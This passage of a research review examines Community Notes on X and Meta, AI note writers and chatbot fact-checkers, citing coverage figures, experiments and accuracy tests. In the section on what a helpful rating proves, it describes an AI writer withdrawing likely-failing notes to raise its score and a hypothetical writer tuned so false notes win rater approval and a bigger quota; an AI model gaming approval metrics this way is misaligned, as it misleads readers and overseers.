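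The table below combines each coverage figure with the 14.9% average reduction that Chuai and colleagues found. It assumes that posts with and without notes spread equally widely and that Meta's notes work as well as X's, which nobody has shown.

| List of false posts | Share with a note | Implied fall in reposts across the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's midterm claims, on X | 6.9% | 1.0% |
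| AFP fact-checks, on X (Mantzarlis) | 20.5% | 3.1% |
| AFP fact-checks, on Instagram (Mantzarlis) | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Meta replied to Mantzarlis that its notes are new, and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with them as its US fact-checking programme did. That may well be true, but the notes would then be going to other posts, and it matters which ones.

For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), a study of the midterms, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. He took them from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. An LLM sorted the notes by topic, and he checked 5% of its labels by hand, agreeing with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had previously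 barred its professional fact-checkers from checking, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks. Because the sample includes only displayed notes, it can show what contributors write about but not how many false posts they missed.

Meta's published totals are even less informative. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about 0.036 notes per contributor. Meta also reports that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. These totals don't show what share of misleading posts got a note, or how quickly. X, by contrast, publishes its algorithm, notes and ratings, so nearly all of the research is about X.

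The gaps matter more now that Meta may replace professional fact-checkers elsewhere. It is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and plans to end its fact-checking programme there if the tests go well. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, has urged the company to keep fact-checking alongside notes. The 3.0% figure supports the board's position, since Meta's contributors are rarely correcting the posts that professionals would have corrected.

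Some of the shortage comes from contributors' interests. Poynter (2024) estimated that only about 13% of the notes on X in the three days before the 2024 US election concerned the election. Fewer than 6% of the roughly 15,000 notes from those days reached helpful status, and popular ones dealt with matters such as whether French has a word for "toes". The bridging rule accounts for more of the shortage. DiResta (2026), who supports notes and has rated them since 2022, writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that for part of the American right it has become an article of faith that elections are rigged and that fact-checkers lie about it. A note on such a claim needs approval from people who think its sources are part of the plot, which is much what the trust view predicts.

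### What readers believe

In the largest experiment on readers' reactions, *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some misleading and some not. On the misleading posts, some participants saw only a warning, attributed to either experts or other users, while others saw a note that explained what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the warnings and were better at identifying misleading posts when they saw notes.

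The added trust came mainly from the note's explanation and much less from its being written by ordinary users. This counts against the idea that notes succeed because people like the source, and suggests professional fact-checkers could earn some of the same trust by putting their reasons under the post.

The improvement in spotting misleading posts is harder to interpret because notes appeared only on misleading posts. Anyone who took a note to mean "false" would have scored well without considering the explanation. An experiment would need to include some wrong notes to show whether participants understood the explanations or simply deferred to them.

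Vu and Saling measured belief more directly. They showed 102 X users from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States six invented posts about homelessness, four with false claims and two with true ones. Participants rated how likely each claim was to be true, from 0 to 100, then saw either a crowd note or a Reuters-style fact-check and rated the claim again.

| Average belief (0–100) | Before crowd note | After crowd note | Before expert check | After expert check |
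|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 55.0 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 49.2 |
| True claims | 73.1 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Discernment | 18.1 | 33.1 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

Discernment rose by 15.0 points with the crowd notes and 8.4 with the expert checks. The paper's title calls crowd notes "as effective" as expert ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The experiment also had no group that rated the claims twice without seeing a correction, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted.

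The result is less impressive as evidence about X because almost half of the gain from crowd notes (7.4 of the 15.0 points) came from notes that confirmed true claims, whereas notes on X are there to correct misleading posts. After reading a correction, people still gave the false claims an average 47% chance of being true. The researchers chose homelessness partly because it is not very politically charged, so resistance might be greater on a more partisan subject.

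In the same experiment, willingness to repost false claims went from 28.7 to 26.3 with crowd notes, which was not a significant change, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction. Willingness to repost true claims rose from 42.4 to 52.7. On X, notes cut the reposting of misleading posts by more than half. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the experiment was poorly able to detect a fall, because some participants said they would not repost anything, before or after the note, and 102 people are too few to detect a small change.

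Embarrassment could also reduce reposts. Someone who reposts a noted post on X shows their followers the correction too, and so risks looking foolish in a way that anonymous survey respondents don't. Rui's account of why authors delete their posts may then apply to the people who share them, and some of the fall in reposts could happen without any change in belief. Repost data can't separate the two explanations, because people who no longer believe a post and people who only fear embarrassment behave in the same way. To distinguish them, researchers could survey people who saw posts whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold, and ask them about the claims a week later.

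Displayed notes can also lead to more negative and angry replies to misleading posts, according to research reviewed in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). The paper also describes an experiment by Kankham and Hou in which both notes and links to related articles made people less likely to believe misleading posts. Notes worked better than articles against rumours of good news, but worse against rumours of bad news. Articles may therefore be more useful against health and election rumours, many of which are alarming.

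The researchers showed all of these participants a correction. Vu and Saling point out that on a real platform, engagement with fact-checks is rare and comes mostly from the heaviest users. They also suggest that people may take the absence of a fact-check as a sign that a post is true. With coverage this thin, even a very small effect of that kind would matter. Suppose that a note lowers belief in a false post by 7.6 points out of 100, as in their experiment, and that 6.9% of false posts have one, as in NewsGuard's sample. If the lack of a note raised belief in the other false posts by just 0.6 points, that would cancel the whole benefit. Wider coverage would make this less likely. AI note writers could supply many more notes, but human raters would still have to agree on them.

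## Does it help when AI writes the notes?

In September 2025, X began letting automated accounts propose notes, which human contributors rate as they rate one another's. A year later the platform was displaying 86% more notes a day, and AI was writing more than half of them. X itself turned out to run the accounts that write most of the displayed AI notes. Raters like AI notes about as much as human ones, perhaps slightly more. But the evaluations have measured only raters' approval, so it is still unclear how many of the displayed AI notes are true.

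### How an AI note writer works

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), all X staff, give the fullest description of the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They explain the rules for all AI note writers and how the Community Writer, which X built and operates, works. They are evaluating their own system, but X has published its data on notes and ratings and the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can check much of what they report.

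An account must first pass an entry test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A third check uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by June 2026, 32 published notes for rating.

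A successful account gets a daily quota, which depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

X lets a new AI writer publish 10 notes a day. The limit then depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% raises the limit to 50 notes a day, and 20% raises it to the maximum of 500. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, so the hit rate is 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day. To publish many more, it would need a much higher hit rate than human writers average.

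AI writers cannot choose posts freely either. X gives them feeds of posts that users have questioned, by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The smallest feed contains the roughly 430 posts a day with the strongest demand for a note, and the largest contains about 24,000 a day. Only writers with good records can use the larger feeds. The median post is about three hours old when it reaches the largest feed, compared with ten hours for the smallest, but a far smaller share of posts in the largest feed end up with a helpful note.

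The Community Writer works through the feeds in four steps:

1. A model predicts which posts could get a helpful note, and discards 83% of the largest feed.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft up to three notes each or decline to write one. X trained one of them on data about which notes people had found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, that repeat recent mistakes or whose sources do not match the images in the post.
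4. The writer submits the remaining notes and checks their ratings every minute. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail.

In June 2026 this process produced about 240,000 drafts. Software discarded five in every six, largely by predicting how people would judge them, and the writer submitted the remaining 40,000 or so. People had the final say on those, and about 3,600 reached helpful status.

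### Do raters prefer AI notes?

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Human notes reached helpful status more often than AI notes (18.0% against 13.1%), but the AI notes were at a disadvantage. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, so its notes tend to arrive later and get fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can fail even if nearly everyone who sees it likes it.

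To get around this, Li and Bakker first set aside the notes' status and looked at individual ratings. On average, 90% of politically neutral raters called an AI note helpful, compared with 77% for a human note. The figures were 80% and 68% among left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. After they adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage shrank to about 1 point on a 100-point scale among right-leaning raters but stayed near 10 points among the other two groups. Because a note needs support from both sides, the small advantage among right-leaning raters matters more than the larger one among neutral raters.

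They then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's algorithm again. The AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that reached helpful status did not differ significantly. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave the two the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time. Raters seem to have only a slight preference for this AI writer's notes.

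R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger advantage. The institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of platforms, analysed all the notes written in the seven months to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. It found that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, also found an advantage for AI notes in the spring of 2026.

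| Study | AI notes that reached helpful status | Human notes that reached helpful status | Which notes the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer's notes and human notes on the same posts |
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All AI and human notes, on any post |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | All AI and human notes since February 2026, on any post |

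The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. AI writers work from lists of posts that many users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone will see. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, the success rate for human notes was twice their rate across the platform. People also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. These made up 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data, but even if none of them succeeded, leaving them out would raise the human success rate only to 10.8%.

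Among notes that had received a verdict, R Street also found that 88.8% of the AI notes were helpful, against 68.5% of the human ones. This measure excludes notes that too few people rated, but a writer can improve its score by withdrawing notes before raters reject them, as the Community Writer now does. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that about 9% of the notes from X's own AI accounts reach helpful status when deleted notes are counted.

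The institute estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if volunteers rated the 7,040 they had neglected. This assumes the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones. As Miller and colleagues point out, contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so the true number is probably lower.

The best human writers still do better than AI. About 22% of the people who had written at least 30 notes had a higher success rate than Li and Bakker's AI writer. DiResta also found that some of the most prolific people did better than X's AI writers. But only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 met X's standard for a "top writer".

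AI writers are weakest at judging whether a post needs a note. In R Street's data, "note not needed" accounted for 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. But raters were less likely to complain of bias or speculation in AI notes. AI notes about politics also succeeded more often, at 15.8% compared with 5.7% for human notes.

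### When people and AI revise notes together

Since February 2026, X has also offered "collaborative notes". Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues found that only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status.

Part of the explanation is that X counts each revision as a separate note, so the 19,146 notes in the study covered only 10,600 posts. But even if every helpful version belonged to a different post, only about 3.3% of the posts would have had a helpful note.

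The shortage of raters matters more. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, but the median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions. Most people who rated a first draft did not rate the second. No other human or AI note was written for 76.5% of the posts, so few contributors may have seen or cared about many of them.

The low success rate therefore doesn't show that human advice made the notes worse. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. Some of this improvement may be chance, because the lowest-scoring drafts improved the most and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second rating. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

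### What a helpful rating proves

Raters on both sides can approve a note without opening its links. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loophole in the voting system and introduces CrowdNotes+, a method for writing health notes with LLMs and evaluating them in three stages. A note must cite relevant evidence and represent it correctly before it is judged on helpfulness.

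The researchers applied the method to 634 human-written health notes that X's raters had found helpful. GPT-4.1, an LLM, judged that 11% of the notes cited irrelevant evidence and another 14% misrepresented their evidence, so a quarter failed before the third stage. Two experts then examined the 89 notes flagged for misrepresenting evidence and found unsupported claims, misreadings of the sources and overly broad conclusions. But they were asked to classify errors that GPT-4.1 had already flagged, so their review does not show how often the model was wrong.

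A note can also fail this test and still be true. For example, one post claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition. The post was false, but the note beneath it cited a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. When medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 for accuracy, they approved 98%, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Both results could be right if most notes are true but many have poor sources. Wu and colleagues also suggest that voters reward fluent writing over accuracy, which is plausible, but they did not test it by varying how the notes were written.

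Those checks all concerned notes written by people. Wu and colleagues also had LLMs write notes for the same posts, and 94% of the best model's notes passed the first two stages, compared with 75% of the human ones. But another LLM judged the notes and may have favoured writing like its own, and the LLM-written notes never appeared on X.

None of the field evaluations described above had independent experts check whether a sample of AI notes was true. They all relied on ratings, or on the note status that ratings determine, so the evidence of errors is anecdotal. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes numerous inaccurate AI notes, including one that dated an incident in September 2025 to "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Raters kept that note off the site. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly said MSNBC's footage of a Boston protest was from 2017,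 but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

The lack of independent checks matters more when software writes the notes, because developers can tune it to win approval. Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong, and raters approve 12% of the accurate notes and 4% of the wrong ones. X then displays 108 accurate notes and 4 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6%. If tuning makes the wrong notes as convincing as the accurate ones, X displays 12 wrong notes and the error rate rises to 10%. The share of the writer's notes that X displays also rises, from 11.2% to 12%. X's formula would therefore give the writer a larger quota, and only someone who checked the notes against the facts would notice the problem.

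### Who writes the notes

In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible to the public each day, according to CJR. One was already the platform's most prolific contributor, though Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, judged that AI writers were not yet replacing people. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of visible notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described this as a shift of power to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

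DiResta reported in October that six accounts run by X had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all the notes that reached helpful status. X had set up Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counted as misleading. Users still decide which notes appear, and outsiders can use the published code to look for bias. But raters can only approve or reject the notes that X's AI writer submits. If it tended to overlook false posts from one side, raters could not correct that by voting. Someone else would have to write the missing notes.

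Outsiders can also write notes with AI, but at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as everyone else's AI writers. DiResta replies that X's engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders have to pay. She has built an AI writer to correct election rumours, and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official has already said in public.

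X responds to the charge that AI is displacing people by saying that the two mostly work on different posts. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note by a person, and 30% had none by AI. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI notes, found them helpful and felt no need to write their own. But the figures would look the same if people who would have written a note were moving on because an AI draft was already there. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes.

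R Street found that people went on writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, which suggests that the early AI writers did not drive them away. But the number of human notes on display seems to have fallen by at least 16% between the arrival of AI writers and September 2026. Miller and colleagues report that the total number displayed each day rose by 86% over that period, so for every 100 notes displayed before, there were 186 after. If X's AI accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, that left 84 for everyone else, including other AI writers.

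AI may not be the cause, because Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* found that the number of active authors had mostly been falling during 2025, before AI wrote many notes. Only 29% of the people who started writing in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. People may also be writing as much as before but getting fewer notes approved. If they are giving up, though, that gives the erosion view some support, because fewer people are practising checking claims and explaining the evidence to someone who disagrees.

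Readers have still gained, with 186 notes rather than 100, and the notes may be arriving sooner. Posts reach the largest feed after about three hours, and R Street found that AI notes that received a verdict typically waited another six hours for it. That suggests a delay of roughly nine hours, which is half the median Chuai and colleagues found in earlier data but still too long to stop most early reposts.

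More drafts do not guarantee that raters will agree on a note. When influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI writers both submitted corrections, but DiResta says none got through the rating process. NewsGuard's finding that 93.1% of false midterm posts had no note dates from October 2026, when AI was already writing most of the displayed notes.

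### Grok's replies and crowd notes

Users who don't want to wait for a note can tag Grok in a reply and ask it about a post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, before X allowed AI note writers. About 18% were requests to verify a claim, and many others asked for information or an explanation.

Grok was much faster than the crowd. It typically answered within three minutes, and for 85.7% of posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. But Grok's median reply had only 44 views, whereas a note is visible to everyone who reads the post after it appears.

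The two systems also overlapped little. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, helpful or not. Posts that prompted more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a note request or a helpful note, after Bobek and colleagues allowed for differences such as the posts' popularity. They suggested that platforms could use such questions to find posts that need checking. X now does this, so asking Grok whether a post is true may also help bring it to an AI note writer.

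## Do AI fact-checks make people more discerning or more deferential?

Recent AI fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate on average, mainly because the verdicts are now usually right. Readers are poor at noticing when a verdict is wrong. In the most direct test so far, wrong verdicts changed people's trust in headlines about two-thirds to four-fifths as much as correct ones did.

### Why catching false headlines was not enough

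The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues is dated, since it tested ChatGPT 3.5 on readers in March 2023, but its detailed results explain how the model could catch 90% of false headlines and still leave readers no better informed. People who had to read ChatGPT's comments on 40 political headlines scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who read no comments, a difference that could be due to chance.

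Nearly all of the 18-point gain from human fact-checks came from true headlines. Belief in those rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones barely changed. ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines, where there was little to gain. On true headlines, it typically replied that the story was possible but that it had no information about it, probably because many of the events were too recent for its training data. Those replies had no clear effect on belief. But belief fell by 12.8 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9.1 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about.

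Every participant saw every headline, so we can add these effects up. A 12.8-point fall on 4 of the 20 true headlines lowers average belief in true headlines by 2.6 points. A 9.1-point rise on 2 of the 20 false headlines raises average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points. Those six headlines account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. The other 34, including the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT got right, made little difference.

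The comparison with human fact-checkers was not quite fair to the AI. Each human check opened with a plain, correct verdict, such as "The above claim is True", and the researchers collected responses to the human checks about a year after the others. The result shows that a clear, correct verdict helps, whether a human or an AI writes it.

Newer models give such verdicts far more often. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used chatbots built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web for events after their training. The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5. The headlines were different, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but the old weakness on true news has largely gone. Having a model that makes fewer mistakes does not change how readers respond to the mistakes that remain.

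### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

X users now routinely ask chatbots to check claims. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language fact-check request that users made on X to Grok or to the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

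The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, a small but significant difference. The versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the public bot, and agreed with the fact-checkers at a rate not significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Some of the public bot's shortfall may therefore come from how X runs it.

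People and bots can agree and still be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when one bot calls a claim true and the other calls it false, at least one must be wrong. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and contradicted each other in this way 13.6% of the time. Their average error rate on these posts was therefore at least 6.8%, and probably a good deal higher. Someone who asked only one bot would not have seen the conflict. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that in the first version of the same research, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading.

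The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an LLM's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. This is the opposite of the 2023 result, most likely because the LLM's verdicts were better.

When participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, however, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were already much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

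Grok's following seems to come from its name, and perhaps from Elon Musk's ownership, more than from what it writes, as the trust view would predict. Both bots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds have been. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models on contentious political questions.

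Fact-checks usually still work on people who distrust the source, but less well. In an earlier experiment with more than 14,000 Americans, which Glauser describes, warning labels from fact-checkers cut the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25% overall and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. AI fact-checks may have an advantage with some sceptical audiences. In September 2025, Hegemann showed simulated posts to 1,450 Republicans. Fact-checks made them less likely to engage with misleading posts, and AI fact-checks had the largest effect (*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, LSE USAPP blog, 2025). However, people may avoid engaging with a flagged post even if they still believe it.

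People may accept AI verdicts partly because they assume machines are objective and precise, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 291 Americans, found that people trusted a fact-checker more when its interface brought this assumption to mind. Such trust could help a good tool reach people who dislike journalists, but it would help a bad tool just as much.

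### Following a chatbot when it is wrong

He and his colleagues tested the effect of politics more directly by building one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot. Besides fact-checking sites, each could search only news outlets from its own side, and each was instructed to reflect that side's principles. The researchers told participants which outlets each chatbot used but did not call either chatbot liberal or conservative. Most participants recognised the slant.

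In the first experiment, 412 Americans used a five-point scale to rate how much they trusted eight political headlines. They then questioned one chatbot about four of the headlines and the other about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots to use for all eight headlines.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
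|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts worked across party lines. People lost about as much trust in false headlines whether or not they saw the chatbot as politically close to them. Their trust in true headlines rose very slightly more when they did see it as close. The clearest exception was for true headlines that favoured the other side, where people gained less trust if they saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as moderate.

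Wrong verdicts also affected trust. When a chatbot called a true headline false, people's trust in that headline fell slightly more than their trust in false headlines fell when a chatbot correctly identified them. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in three of the four comparisons, although not always significantly, so a chatbot may cast doubt on true news even when it only reports that it cannot find an answer.

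People resisted somewhat when a chatbot called a false headline true, evidently because of their own doubts. They had trusted those headlines less to begin with, which left more room for trust to rise, but it rose by only 0.45 and 0.27 points.

We can use these figures to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. In the first experiment, correct verdicts widened the gap in trust between true and false headlines by 0.93 + 0.78, or 1.71 points. Wrong verdicts narrowed it by 0.96 + 0.45, or 1.41. If a chatbot is right about a share *a* of both kinds of headline and never answers "unverifiable", the gap changes by

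1.71 × *a* − 1.41 × (1 − *a*)

A chatbot with 90% accuracy would widen the gap by 1.40 points, and one with 60% accuracy would widen it by 0.46. A chatbot with accuracy below about 45% would do more harm than good. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a break-even point of 40%. The break-even point would be 50% for people who followed right and wrong verdicts equally and zero for people who ignored every wrong verdict, so the participants were much closer to deference than to perfect judgement.

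One weakness of this estimate is that the chatbots probably made their mistakes on the more confusing headlines, which people may also have found harder to judge. The experiments also measured trust in a headline's information, which is not quite the same as belief, and had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Even so, the results don't fully fit either the accuracy view or the trust view, because wrong verdicts did more damage than the accuracy view would imply and the source's political slant mattered less than the trust view suggests.

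Politics mattered little here, though naming Grok divided people by party, perhaps because these chatbots had no famous name or owner. They also had to cite a fact-checking site where possible, so a conservative who used the left-leaning chatbot would often have got much the same verdict as from the right-leaning one.

People still preferred their own side's chatbot when they had a choice. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Choosing a politically matched chatbot can therefore affect which verdict people get, even if the match hardly changes how they react to it.

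### What an always-correct AI cannot show

Some experiments avoid the problem of wrong answers by leaving them out. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims, then showed them an AI's answer to a related question and let them revise their judgement. The answers were always correct, though participants did not know it. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. (The researchers had excluded ten people who scored below 50% on this task, which may have raised the averages slightly.)

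Readers who weigh the evidence and readers who copy the answer would both improve in such an experiment. It found that people were right 80.0% of the time when the AI was right, but it did not measure how often they would be right when the AI was wrong, which the formula for assisted accuracy also needs.

Two hypothetical groups of readers could respond differently to wrong answers and still both produce the published result. The first group ignores wrong answers, so its accuracy stays at 63.3% when the AI is wrong. The second follows wrong answers as much as right ones, so a wrong answer lowers its accuracy by the same 16.7 points, to 46.6%.

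| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of readers who ignore wrong answers | Accuracy of readers who follow them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 68.3% | 56.6% |

Discerning and deferential readers gain about the same amount from an accurate AI. When the AI is right half the time, discerning readers still gain 8 points, while deferential readers gain nothing. The published experiment tested only an accurate AI (the first row), so its results don't show which group its participants resemble.

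Participants in the same study also judged matters of opinion, on which the AI was equally likely to support or oppose their initial view. The share who agreed with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, almost as large an increase as on the factual claims. So people moved towards the AI even when there was no correct answer. They may have found its arguments reasonable, and their beliefs did shift further on factual claims. But the whole 16.7-point gain should not be treated as evidence that people could recognise the truth.

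The researchers also varied the wording, writing hedged, neutral and highly confident versions of each answer without changing its substance. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a confident one. Hedging therefore weakens good advice, so it would help readers only if a chatbot hedged mostly when it was likely to be wrong.

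### How accurate the checkers are

If people largely follow AI verdicts, the accuracy of those verdicts matters a great deal. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 15 models were given more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models, all now old, dated from mid-2024 to early 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2.

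The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six categories equal weight. A model scores well in a category by assigning it most of the claims that belong there and few that don't. Standard models without web search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason before answering scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores, apparently because they rarely found and cited useful pages.

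These scores understate how well the models tell true claims from false ones, because a model that chooses "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets no credit. Earlier research found that even GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false.

Scores improved greatly when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries for each claim. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack the right information, and that carefully chosen evidence can make them reliable. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and a set of six or nine included the correct article 98% of the time, so a model could do well by finding that article and copying its rating. The test shows that an LLM can deliver an existing fact-check to someone who asks about the same claim, which is useful, but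 not that it can judge a claim nobody has checked.

The same doubt applies to web search. When GPT-4o could search the web, it linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Many of the false headlines that He and colleagues used also came from fact-checking sites, so their chatbots could often find a published answer. This kind of AI fact-checking depends on human fact-checkers continuing to publish.

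AI fact-checking is weakest in the first hours of a news story, when there may be nothing reliable to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people turning to Grok in June 2025 as fake footage of air strikes and recycled videos spread on X. Glauser mentions a case in which Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against relying on a single Grok verdict about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but notes that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong over many posts and may improve with time.

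Newer models have not all reached the same standard. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six of them on questions about voting in the US midterms. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3 scored 66%, and the other three scored between 61% and 66%. Overall, 12% of the answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. Two answers from Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. People who defer to a chatbot therefore face quite different risks depending on which one they use.

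### Helping people notice mistakes

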